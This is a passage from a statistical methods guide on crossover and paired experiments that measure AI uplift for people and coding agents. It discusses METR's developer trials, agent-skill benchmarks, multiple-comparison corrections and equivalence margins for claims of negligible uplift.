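Part of this saving comes from getting two results from each person, so a crossover needs half as many people as separate groups even if ρ is zero, though each person works twice as long. With ρ = 0.6, a crossover needs 40% as many task attempts as separate groups. Adjusting separate groups for a pre-test with the same correlation, as CUPED does, would still require 64% as many participants as without the adjustment.

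The relevant ρ is the correlation between a person's result on one task with AI and their result on a different task without it. This correlation is lower than the one between two ordinary tests if AI helps some people much more than others, so an experimenter should estimate it from a pilot that includes both arms.

### Period effects and carryover

People often do better on the second task because of practice, or worse because they are tired. Suppose AI adds 5 points and practice adds 10. The group that starts with AI scores 5 points lower with AI than without it (5 − 10), and the group that starts without AI scores 15 points higher with it (5 + 10). The average of the two differences is 5, the true uplift.

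The analyst has to average the two group results, not the results of all participants. With 24 people in the first group and 27 in the second, averaging over all 51 would leave 3/51 of the period effect in the estimate, or about 0.6 points here.

Carryover is an effect of the first condition that persists into the second. Adding it to the same calculation gives

AI first: uplift − period effect − carryover from AI

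AI second: uplift + period effect + carryover from working without AI

average: uplift − (carryover from AI − carryover from working without AI)/2

Equal carryover from both conditions cancels, because it acts like a period effect. Unequal carryover biases the estimate by half the difference. If working with AI raises people's scores on the next task by 6 points and working without it raises them by 2, a true uplift of 5 points appears as 3. If the carryovers are swapped, the same uplift appears as 7.

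AI help is especially likely to cause unequal carryover because people keep what they learned. A programmer who watches an AI model find a bug with an unfamiliar debugging tool can use that tool an hour later without the model. If participants retain the whole benefit and working alone teaches them nothing, the crossover measures only half the uplift. But someone who lets the model do the work may learn less than someone who struggles through the task alone, which would bias the estimate upwards. The experimenter usually can't know the direction of the bias in advance.

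The usual precaution is a washout, an interval between the periods. In a drug trial, it gives the first drug time to leave the body. A few weeks may be enough for people to recover from fatigue or forget a particular image, but they can remember a useful technique for years. A long washout also gives participants more time to drop out or to practise with AI outside the study.

It also gives the AI model time to change. If the provider updates the model between the periods, the group that starts with AI uses the old version and the other group uses the new one, so the result averages the effects of the two versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for this reason.

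### Why testing for carryover first is unsound

Some analysts test for unequal carryover before choosing how to estimate the uplift. They use both periods unless the test detects unequal carryover, in which case they compare the groups on the first period only, which carryover cannot affect.

The carryover test compares the groups' total scores over both periods, because the AI effect and the period effect contribute equally to both totals. But the totals include the differences in skill between people that the crossover was meant to remove. The standard error of the estimated carryover bias is therefore √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times that of the uplift, or twice as large when ρ is 0.6. At that ρ, if a crossover has 80% power to detect a certain uplift, a carryover test at the lenient 10% level would detect a bias of the same size in only about 40% of studies. Failing to detect carryover is therefore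 weak evidence that there is none.

The procedure also increases false positives. If there is no carryover and no uplift, the carryover test is still significant 10% of the time, mostly when one group happens to contain more capable people. The analyst then compares the same unbalanced groups on first-period data. With ρ = 0.6, that comparison is significant in about 40% of these cases, which raises the overall false positive rate from 5% to about 8.5%.

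The experimenter should therefore choose the analysis before seeing the data. If large, lasting learning is plausible, separate groups are safer than a crossover. The first-period estimate is a useful check to report, but it is too imprecise to replace the main analysis. In a crossover with 80% power and ρ = 0.6, the first period alone has about 24% power.

### Balancing tasks against conditions

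If everyone did task A with AI and task B without it, the measured uplift would include any difference in difficulty between the tasks. In *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?*, Guglielmi, Arnoudova and colleagues (2025) plan to avoid this with four groups. Each participant will extend a travel-booking system and a brick-breaking game, one with automatic suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot and one without. In the table, the period effect is how much better people do in the second period, and the task effect is how much better they do on task B.

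| Group | First period | Second period | Expected result with AI minus result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, task A | No AI, task B | uplift − period effect − task effect |
| 2 | AI, task B | No AI, task A | uplift − period effect + task effect |
| 3 | No AI, task A | AI, task B | uplift + period effect + task effect |
| 4 | No AI, task B | AI, task A | uplift + period effect − task effect |

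The average over the four groups is the uplift. Groups 1 and 3 would be enough to calculate it, because everyone in them does task A first, so the task effect merges with the period effect. With all four groups, the analyst can also distinguish the effect of practice from the effect of an easier second task. The plan includes a 15-minute break and a test for carryover, but the break mainly relieves fatigue, and the test has the weakness described above.

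Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, used the same four-group arrangement with 60 students at two universities, who had 20 minutes for each programming task. Some effects of AI appeared in only one period: a measure of brain activity associated with mental effort was lower with AI during the first task, and students blinked more with AI during the second. Carryover cannot have affected the first result, but the second could partly reflect that the students using AI had just finished a task without it.

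Studies like these contain many people but only two tasks. If the variance of the effect across tasks is 0.03, as in the running example, the average over two tasks estimates the effect in the wider task population with a standard error of at least 12 points, no matter how many people take part. Giving different participants different pairs of tasks from a larger pool would reduce this error.

### Two completed crossovers

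In some tasks, people can reasonably repeat the same items. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked high-school students to decide whether knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. They randomised 68 students, 34 to start with AI and 34 to start without it. The students were to judge the same 50 images in two sessions, separated by a 28-day washout. Ten who started with AI and seven who started without it missed the second session, which left 51. The AI model was deliberately imperfect and agreed with the original labels on 35 of the 50 images.

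Accuracy against those labels rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it (p = 0.002). A student who remembered an image could have repeated the AI model's advice in the session without AI. A test for carryover gave p = 0.554, but with 51 people it could have missed a real effect.

The sessions with AI provide a better check. In these, students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer and could then change it. Their accuracy before seeing the answer was also 60.4%. Seeing it led them to correct 184 wrong diagnoses and change 59 right ones to wrong ones, a gain of 4.9 percentage points over the 2,550 judgements. Both diagnoses come from the same trial, so practice and carryover between sessions cannot explain the gain. But this comparison measures the value of advice to someone who has already committed to an answer, which may differ from the value of having AI from the start.

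A crossover design cannot correct a faulty answer key. Three radiology doctors regraded the images and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, scored against the new grades, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the main analysis found no significant effect (p = 0.178).

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, studied a task in which learning was much more likely to carry over. They asked 34 computer engineering students to find flaws, such as vague or contradictory wording, in software requirements. The students inspected a 40-item document for the game Arkanoid and, a week later, a 39-item document for the game Snake, using ChatGPT in only one of the two sessions. Their F1 score, which combines the share of reported flaws that were correct with the share of actual flaws found, was about 8% lower with ChatGPT,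 although the 95% intervals for the two conditions overlapped. ChatGPT did not significantly change how long the work took.

Scores rose by about 12% between sessions for students who started without ChatGPT and by about 7% for those who started with it. Broccia and colleagues conclude that starting with ChatGPT slowed learning. But one group gained access to ChatGPT in the second session while the other lost it, so the difference in gains includes the effect of ChatGPT itself and cannot establish that conclusion.

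The groups' scores over both sessions are more relevant. Students who started without ChatGPT did slightly better overall. This would be expected if students learned more slowly with ChatGPT, but with 17 students in each group it could easily be chance. If the slower learning is real, a plain crossover average would understate the harm ChatGPT did. The general improvement between sessions may not be due to learning, because everyone inspected the Snake document second and it may have been easier.

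### METR's trial with experienced developers

A study can also switch each person between conditions many times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to their project for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

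The developers listed the issues they intended to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each issue then had an equal chance of being assigned to the arm that allowed AI or the arm that didn't. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the code. Because the issues were defined before randomisation, a developer couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

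Each issue was in only one arm, so the pairing was by developer, not by task. Frequent random switching avoids a problem with two-period designs, where the previous condition is always the opposite of the current one. With a separate coin flip for every issue, the previous issue is equally likely to have allowed AI whichever arm the current one is in, so skills developers pick up from AI benefit both arms equally on average. Carryover cancels if it only adds to or subtracts from the result.

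That argument holds only if the order of work is unrelated to the assignment. Developers chose the order after learning which issues allowed AI, and they sometimes worked on several at once. Becker and colleagues could not determine whether this affected the result.

Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

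The raw difference in average times was 34%. The issues that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long each would take without it, and adjusting for this in a regression reduced the estimate to 19%. Although the developers were wrong about the effect of AI, their forecasts were good covariates because they were made before the assignment and had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

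Compliance was good but imperfect. In the screen recordings METR labelled, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the issues that allowed it, and there were three cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings. The 19% is therefore the effect of having AI available.

Developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, but developers could also have caused it by abandoning issues they had to do without AI. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had not left issues unfinished by accident, and they judged the issues dropped on purpose to be typical.

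They also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence against six and for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the unreliability of the AI tools. They caution that the trial was too small to establish effects in subgroups. The overall result was surprising and should be taken seriously, but it applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large, mature projects.

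### What selection did to the follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 and again randomised individual tasks. It included 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Developers earned $50 an hour.

| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
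|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial had more than three times as many tasks, but its result was less useful. According to METR (2026), a growing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial missed many of the keenest AI users. The lower pay probably contributed to these refusals. Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

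This kind of selection had already begun in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

Adding more tasks does not correct the bias that arises when developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI reduces the time needed by 10% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is 25%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 80 tasks is about 16%. Randomisation gives a fair comparison for those 80 tasks, but a larger trial would only estimate the 16% more precisely.

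Dropping tasks after assignment is worse, because it makes the arms unequal. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the arm without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose that AI has no effect, and that half of all tasks take 2 hours and the other half take 10. If developers abandon half of the long tasks in the arm without AI, the average time there falls from 6 hours to about 4.7, and AI appears to make tasks take 29% longer.

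Measurement also became harder, because developers who ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while waiting for an agent, struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some reported that the quality of the finished work differed between the arms.

METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 and that its estimates are likely lower bounds, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the gain. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), shows how much the missing work could matter. It estimated a speedup of about 20% after allowing for differences between tasks and between developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

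Randomising developers instead of tasks would give them no reason to withhold particular tasks. But those assigned to work entirely without AI would be even more likely to refuse, and the study would lose the precision of comparing each person with themselves. Surveys avoid the assignment problem, but people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, as METR (2026) acknowledges. The developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

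METR's later pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI, randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose an easier task. However, the result compares two models on one task, so it doesn't estimate the uplift over working without AI.

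### When agents have carryover

If an agent starts every run with fresh files and an empty memory, nothing carries over, so a paired agent study needs no washout period. But anything that persists from one run to the next can cause carryover.

Persistent memory is the clearest case. Suppose an agent does a task with a skill file, saves notes that include the file's main advice, and reads those notes when it repeats the task without the file. If the notes are as useful as the file and the order of the two runs is randomized for each task, the measured uplift is half the true uplift, as it would be with a person who retains everything. If the run with the file always comes first, the measured uplift is zero.

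Carryover can also come through the task environment. If a customer-service agent issues a refund in the first run, the customer may already have it when the second run starts. Deleting the agent's working directory would not undo the refund, so before each run the experimenter has to restore every database, account and remote repository that the agent can change.

A shared cache, which stores data for reuse, can also give the second run an advantage. If the first run downloads a large software package, the second can load it from the cache and have more time left before the time limit. Both arms should start with the cache empty or with the same contents. A cache that stores complete model responses is more harmful, because it can return the same answer to repeated requests and make the agent look more consistent than it is.

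Resetting memory is the wrong choice for studying how a skill performs in an agent that learns over weeks of use. The experimenter can instead run several copies of the agent in each arm, each with its own memory, through the same series of tasks. Each copy is a cluster, so if ten copies per arm each complete 100 tasks, each arm has ten independent histories, not 1,000 independent runs.

### Interleaving the arms

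Changes to a hosted model are the agent counterpart of a period effect. If the two arms run on different days, these changes can look like an effect of the help, so the experimenter should alternate runs from the two arms over the same period.

To interleave the arms, the experimenter shuffles the tasks, flips a coin for each one to decide which arm goes first, and runs the other arm immediately afterwards. If the model changes halfway through the study, both arms' averages then shift by about the same amount, so the difference between them stays about the same. The change can distort only the few pairs in progress at the time, unless it also affects how much the file helps.

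When each task is run several times, each round should include both arms. The two runs of a pair can also start at the same moment, provided they don't compete for the same processor or request quota. If they do compete, longer runs with the file can slow down their partners, and the help in one arm then affects the results in the other.

Recording the start time of every run lets the analyst plot both arms' success rates over time. A sudden drop in both suggests a change in the model or its server.

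### Reusing old control runs

Using old runs without the help as the baseline avoids the need for new ones, but it can hide a real improvement. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on 24 consulting-helpdesk tasks in which an agent without skills passed 25.8% of new attempts, compared with 33.8% of earlier attempts at the same tasks. Against the old runs, a skill that raised the pass rate by 8 points would have appeared to have no effect.

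Some of the gap may be due to chance. It would be about two standard errors if the pilot had a run variance of 0.12 and, like many comparisons in the main study, five new and ten old runs per task. But the skills in the main study changed average success rates by less than 4 percentage points on each of the two benchmarks, so even half of the gap would matter.

Kang and colleagues compared new runs with skills to earlier runs without them for three of the five task groups in one benchmark and for all of the task groups in the other. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out changes in the hosted model between the earlier and new runs. Their comparisons between kinds of skill are safer because they do not depend on the earlier runs.

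Repeating a few old control runs to check that they are still valid can miss a large change in control results. With one new run on each of 100 tasks, a run variance of 0.12 and a very large archive, the estimated change has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The check would have 80% power only for changes of nearly 10 points or more, twice the uplift in the running example. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,200 new runs, more than the 848 in a complete new control arm for the cheapest design in that example.

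Old runs are still useful for planning, for example to identify tasks that the agent always or never completes, but the uplift estimate should come from new runs in both arms.

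## What paired experiments on agent skills have found

Some published experiments on agent skills report average gains of more than 15 points, while others find no significant effect for most skills. This apparent disagreement arises partly because the studies vary greatly in the smallest effect they could have detected.

The table below covers four studies of skills and one of context files. A context file, such as AGENTS.md, describes a code repository to agents working in it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without such files.

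The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors. The standard errors come from published intervals where those exist, and otherwise from the spread of the published results or the variances of the running example (marked "about" or "at least"). Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from a study's observed effect, and these figures do not use it.

| Study | Tasks | Runs per task in each arm | Uplift in points | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
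|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one configuration | 87 | 3 | +4.1 to +25.7 | about ±7 | about 10 |
| *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* | 947 pairs of runs | 1 or 2 | +21.3 | +19.0 to +23.5 | 3 |
| *SWE-Skills-Bench*, one skill | 10 | 1 in each of 4 configurations | −17.0 to +17.7 | at least ±5 | at least 6 |
| *SWE-Skills-Bench*, all skills | 980 | 1 in each of 4 configurations | +0.3 | about −0.4 to +1.1 | about 1 |
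| Kang and colleagues, support tasks | 514 | 5 with skills, 5 or 10 without | −0.5 to +3.8 | ±2 | 3 |
| Kang and colleagues, professional tasks | 480 | 5 with skills, 10 without | +0.4 to +1.6 | ±1.4 | 2 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' own files | 138 | 1 for each of 4 agents | +2.4 | about ±5 | about 7 |

### Large average gains

Skills improved the scores of all 18 combinations of model and harness that Li and colleagues tested, with gains from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. A test of one combination could reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more, so the three smallest gains (4.1, 7.1 and 8.4 points) are weak evidence on their own. The average gain of 16.6 points is much firmer, because its standard error would be only about 3.3 points even if the effect variance were three times that of the running example. However, the 18 results all come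 from the same tasks and skills, so they are not independent.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three models in each of three harnesses, again with three runs per arm. All nine combinations improved, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness gained 11.9 points, compared with 19.7 in the original study. The difference between two such gains has a standard error of about 4.3 points from run-to-run noise, so the 7.8-point gap could be due to chance.

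The two studies' set-ups also differed. Cheng and colleagues told the agent in their prompts to use the skills, and the benchmark's tasks may have changed between the studies. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that its 87-task version shared only 79 tasks with an earlier 86-task version, and that some of those 79 had new instructions, skills or environments.

On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the combination determines whether a skill helps, but three runs per arm are too few to support this. If a skill had no effect and the agent had a 10% chance of success on every run, nine combinations would still show at least one gain and at least one loss on about 75% of tasks.

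One of their cases is more convincing because the traces show a mechanism for the failure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed an exam-scheduling task in all three runs without skills and timed out in all three with them. The skills favoured integer programming, which the agent struggled to get working, although the task also allowed simpler methods.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* reports the largest average lift and one of the narrowest intervals. If its 947 pairs were independent, the interval would run from 19.7 to 23.0 points. Resampling whole skills gives an interval of 19.0 to 23.5 points, which is 35% wider but still far from zero.

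The choice of score is a bigger concern than sampling error. The composite score averages six measures, one of which checks whether the agent read the expected skill file and ran its script. An agent without the skill can hardly do either. That measure rose by 32.6 points, while final-answer accuracy rose by 14.3. Even the accuracy measure includes a question about whether the agent identified the correct skill, so the outcome-only lift of 18.0 points may also be slightly too high.

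The average is also a poor guide to the effect of any one skill. The 58 skills have about 16 pairs each, enough to detect an effect of roughly 18 points or more.

### Null results for single skills

*SWE-Skills-Bench* used a language model to write ten tasks based on each of 98 public software-engineering skills. In each of four combinations of model and harness, an agent attempted every task once with the skill and once without it, and was scored on the share of automated checks its work passed. For each skill, the researchers averaged the four differences in score on each task and applied an exact sign-flip test to the ten averages. They labelled four skills "Golden" (significantly helpful), two "Harmful" and 92 "Ineffective".

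In the paper, "Ineffective" means only that tests on ten requirements showed no effect in either direction. The published results allow a rough estimate of how large an effect those tests could have missed. The two scores differed by at least 50 points in 240 of the 3,920 pairs, and by more than 60 points in about half of those. These large differences alone imply that the score difference in a single pair has a standard deviation of at least 13.7 points. For a typical skill, the average over ten requirements and four combinations then has a standard error of at least 2.2 points. A skill that truly added 5 points would therefore be labeled "Ineffective" about half the time or more.

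The sign-flip test compares the average effect with how much the effect varies between requirements, so a small consistent gain can be significant when a large uneven one is not. The skill fastapi-patterns earned the label "Golden" by raising scores 3.2 points, although vitest-unit-testing raised them 10.1 points without earning it. Most of the gain from vitest-unit-testing came from one combination, in which the agent installed the necessary testing tools on four of ten requirements without the skill and on all ten with it. In the other three combinations, the agent nearly always installed them even without the skill.

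Tests within a single combination were even weaker. Both runs had the same score in 69% of the pairs, and these pairs don't affect a test that works by flipping the signs of the differences. At least six of the ten differences must therefore be nonzero for a test to reach the 5% level. If the tied pairs were spread evenly over the skills, only about one test in 20 would have had that many nonzero differences. Six of the 392 tests were significant.

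Of the 240 large differences, 122 were gains and 118 were losses, a nearly even split that run-to-run variation alone could produce. The researchers found that the assisted run's files were missing or misplaced in 39 of the 118 large losses, and the unassisted run's files in none. However, the unassisted run passed at least half of the checks in all of those pairs, which it could hardly have done with its files missing. A fair comparison would also count missing or misplaced files among the 122 large gains.

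The traces provide better evidence of harm. One agent with a skill for automating GitHub workflows repeatedly saved its files in the folder named in the skill's template, although the task named a different folder. Its score on one requirement fell from 100% to 12.5%.

### Why both kinds of result can be right

*SWE-Skills-Bench* had little power to detect the effect of any one skill but much more to detect the average effect of all 98. The average uplift was 0.34 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.4 points judging by the spread of the skills' results, so the study would easily have detected an average gain of several points. Low power therefore explains many of the 92 "Ineffective" labels, but not why the average is so much lower than the 16.6 points that Li and colleagues found.

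The two studies tested different skills on different tasks. Li and colleagues used hand-picked skills and screened out tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Their agents passed only 34% of runs without skills, which left much room for improvement. *SWE-Skills-Bench* took its skills from a public marketplace, and its agents already passed 77% of the checks without them. Dong and colleagues observe that the evidence for skills comes almost entirely from studies in which someone picked the right skill by hand.

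In Li and colleagues' experiment, the effect of a skill depended heavily on its source. In three combinations, the researchers had the agent write its own skills before starting the task. With these skills, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills, while hand-picked skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same combinations.

The average gain can also be large even if most skills are useless. If skills raised the success rate by 65 points on a quarter of tasks and did nothing on the rest, the average gain would be about 16 points. The best skill in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, viper-configuration, shows how a skill can have a large effect. Agents were expected to use a particular software library. They used it in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of 40 without it, and the score was 17.7 points higher with the skill.

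### Gains of a few points

Kang and colleagues had a language model write skills from records of an agent's earlier runs. They compared workflow plans, which list steps in order, with ontologies, which describe the objects and rules in a business without prescribing an order. For each form, the model saw either successful runs only, a mixture of successes and failures, or the same mixture without being told which runs had succeeded. The agent attempted every task five times with each of the six resulting kinds of skill.

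On the 514 customer- and employee-support tasks, workflow plans based on labelled successes and failures gave the best result, raising the pass rate by 3.8 points (interval 1.5 to 6.1). The published intervals, from a bootstrap over tasks, imply a standard error of about 1.1 points, close to what the variances of the running example predict. The study could therefore detect gains of about 3 points, far smaller than most other studies could detect. However, its control runs were old, a separate weakness that the narrow interval does not reflect.

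Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files written by a repository's developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points (p = 0.21), while files generated by a language model lowered it by 0.5 points on one set of tasks (p = 0.87) and 2 points on another (p = 0.37). They conclude that context files do not generally improve performance. With 138 tasks and one run per arm, however, they could reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more, so they could easily have missed a useful improvement of 3 or 4 points. The evidence on cost is much clearer. Generated files made the agents 20% to 23% more expensive to run.

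### Many comparisons at once

*SWE-Skills-Bench* tested 98 skills and found six significant results. If none of the skills had any effect, researchers testing each at the 5% level should still expect up to about five significant results by chance. The researchers got the same six results with two other tests, but this is little reassurance because all three tests used the same data.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 98 skills, the threshold becomes 0.05/98, or about 0.0005. With ten requirements, the smallest p-value that a two-sided sign-flip test can give is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so no skill could have passed, even if it had improved the score on every requirement. Each skill would have needed at least 12 requirements to pass.

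Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer significant results. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that fails. When a study screens many skills to choose a few for further testing, researchers can instead apply a less strict standard and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

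Whether a result stays significant after correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests the correction includes. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, gave an agent notes from a related task and tested it once under each condition on 100 tasks. In one comparison, adding a record of the earlier actions to a short summary produced 14 gains and two losses, for an exact p-value of 0.004. Holm's method raises this to 0.025 within a group of six related comparisons, but the result is no longer significant when the correction covers all 24 comparisons in the study. Researchers should therefore choose the group based on the claim they want to make, before they see the results.

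Zhang and Lin also compared notes from a failed attempt with notes from its corrected version. They interpret the ten gains and ten losses as evidence that the correction helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but run-to-run variation alone could produce the same counts.

Kang and colleagues report 48 intervals, one for each of six kinds of skill in each of eight business areas. Nine exclude zero, of which six are gains and three are losses. Chance would produce about 1.2 gains and 1.2 losses, so some of the gains are probably real, but the three losses are much less certain. All six kinds of skill share the same control runs, so an unusually good or bad set of controls could produce several false results at once.

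### How weak studies exaggerate effects

Reporting only statistically significant results can overstate a real effect. Suppose 1,000 teams each test the skill file from the running example, which truly adds 5 points, on their own sample of 100 tasks with one run per arm. About 159 teams will measure a gain above the 10.2 points needed for significance, and two will find a significant loss. If only the teams with significant gains publish, the average published gain will be 12.9 points, more than twice the true gain.

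Larger studies exaggerate less because their threshold is lower:

| Study design | Gain needed for significance | Teams per 1,000 with a significant gain | Average gain they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run per arm | 10.2 points | 159 | 12.9 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs per arm | 5.5 points | 433 | 7.5 points |
| 848 tasks, 1 run per arm | 3.5 points | 800 | 5.6 points |

Statisticians call an exaggerated effect size a Type M (magnitude) error and an effect in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Card and colleagues warn of both in language-model research. Published improvements on MRPC, which tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, averaged 0.63 points, but the test could reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more.

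In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, all six significant results within single combinations exceeded 10 points in magnitude, which is consistent with exaggeration. One was a 14.7-point loss from a statistics skill, but the same skill showed a nonsignificant 26.5-point gain in another combination.

### Three promising changes and their confirmation tests

Selecting the best of several variants exaggerates its advantage, even without a significance test, because the winner was probably lucky. Nguyen (2026) documents this in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, using 5,024 agent runs from the development of drydock-eval, a set of tools for testing small coding agents for a competition.

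Nguyen made three attempts to improve an agent built on a small Gemma 4 model. Each attempt began with a screen that ran the unchanged agent and several variants twice on the same 48 tasks. Nguyen then compared the variant that solved the most tasks with the unchanged agent on new tasks, running each agent four times per task.

| What changed | Variants in the screen | Lead of the best variant | Expected lead if all were equal | New tasks | Gain on new tasks | One-sided p-value |
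|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the prompt | 5 | 6.2 points | 2.4 points | 72 | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| How the agent edits files | 2 | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | 128 | −0.39 points | 0.60 |
| An added agent step | 2 | 5.2 points | 1.2 points | 128 | +4.10 points | 0.04 |

The expected leads come from noise in the screens. Each arm's score had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points between repetitions, so the best of five equally good variants scores on average 1.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, above their true level. Nguyen calculates that luck alone would produce leads at least as large as the observed ones with probabilities of 9%, 59% and 10%.

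All five prompt variants beat the unchanged agent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they shared one baseline. If that baseline scored low by chance, every variant's lead was inflated. It solved 19 of 96 runs, compared with 21 and 20 in the other two screens.

None of the three changes passed the confirmation test. Nguyen's rule, fixed beforehand, required a gain of at least 3.45 points and a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025, with tasks grouped by code repository. The added agent step produced a large enough gain, but its p-value was too high. Nguyen calls it "not confirmed", which does not mean it has no effect. According to the plan for that test, it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true gain of the required size.

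The step very probably helped on the 128 tasks tested, because the gain of 4.10 points is 2.9 times the standard deviation of run-to-run noise. But most of the gain came from three of the 19 repositories, so it may not carry over to other repositories.

A confirmation set works because the luck that put a variant first in the screen does not carry over to new data. Rerunning the same tasks would remove the luck from run-to-run variation, but the variant might still lead because those tasks happened to suit it. New tasks remove both kinds of luck. Researchers must choose the variant, the tasks and the analysis before the test and then keep to them. In Nguyen's simulations, a useless change passed less than 2% of the time under the original rule, but 32% to 41% of the time if the analyst could drop the worst tasks after seeing the results.

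The same approach would suit the six skills that *SWE-Skills-Bench* labelled as helpful or harmful. A follow-up would need six tests instead of 98, so the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0083. Eight new requirements per skill could reach that threshold if the skill changed the outcome in the same direction on all eight, but a realistic study would need more.

Confirmation tests use up tasks. After seeing the result for the file-editing change, Nguyen tested the added agent step on the same 128 tasks and disclosed this reuse in the plan. By the end, the experiments had used 479 of the 579 available tasks, and 68 of the remaining 100 came from a single repository. A screen would have needed about 830 runs per arm, instead of 96, to rank the variants reliably, which is more than a confirmation test takes. Nguyen therefore recommends using small screens to catch broken variants and saving most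 of the runs for confirmation.

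## When a study can support a claim of little or no uplift

If a small study wrongly suggests that a skill file is useless, the worst result is usually that nobody installs it. The same mistake is far more dangerous when the study tests whether an AI model helps people plan a biological attack. A developer who wants to release the model needs evidence that it gives attackers little uplift, and a study too small to detect uplift can look like that evidence.

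A company that hopes to show a benefit has a reason to run a large study, because a small one will probably find nothing significant. This also gives a company that hopes to find no uplift a reason to keep its study small. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication, because researchers can virtually always achieve this with small enough samples.

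Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal accepted the hypothesis of no effect. The review of AI safety trials in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the control group on plans for acquiring bioweapons. The difference was not significant, but a result like that is a reason to run a larger trial.

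### Comparing the upper bound with a margin

To support a claim of little uplift, researchers can fix an equivalence margin, m, before the study. This is the largest uplift that would still count as negligible. The study supports the claim if

measured uplift + 1.645 × standard error < m

The left side is a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true uplift is m or more, the bound falls below m in at most 5% of studies. The test therefore assumes that the uplift is too large unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption.

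In the opening example, 100 tasks with one run per arm gave a measured uplift of 5 points and a standard error of 5.2. The upper bound is 13.5 points, so the study cannot support a claim that the uplift is below 5. Even if the measured uplift were zero, the upper bound would be 8.5 points.

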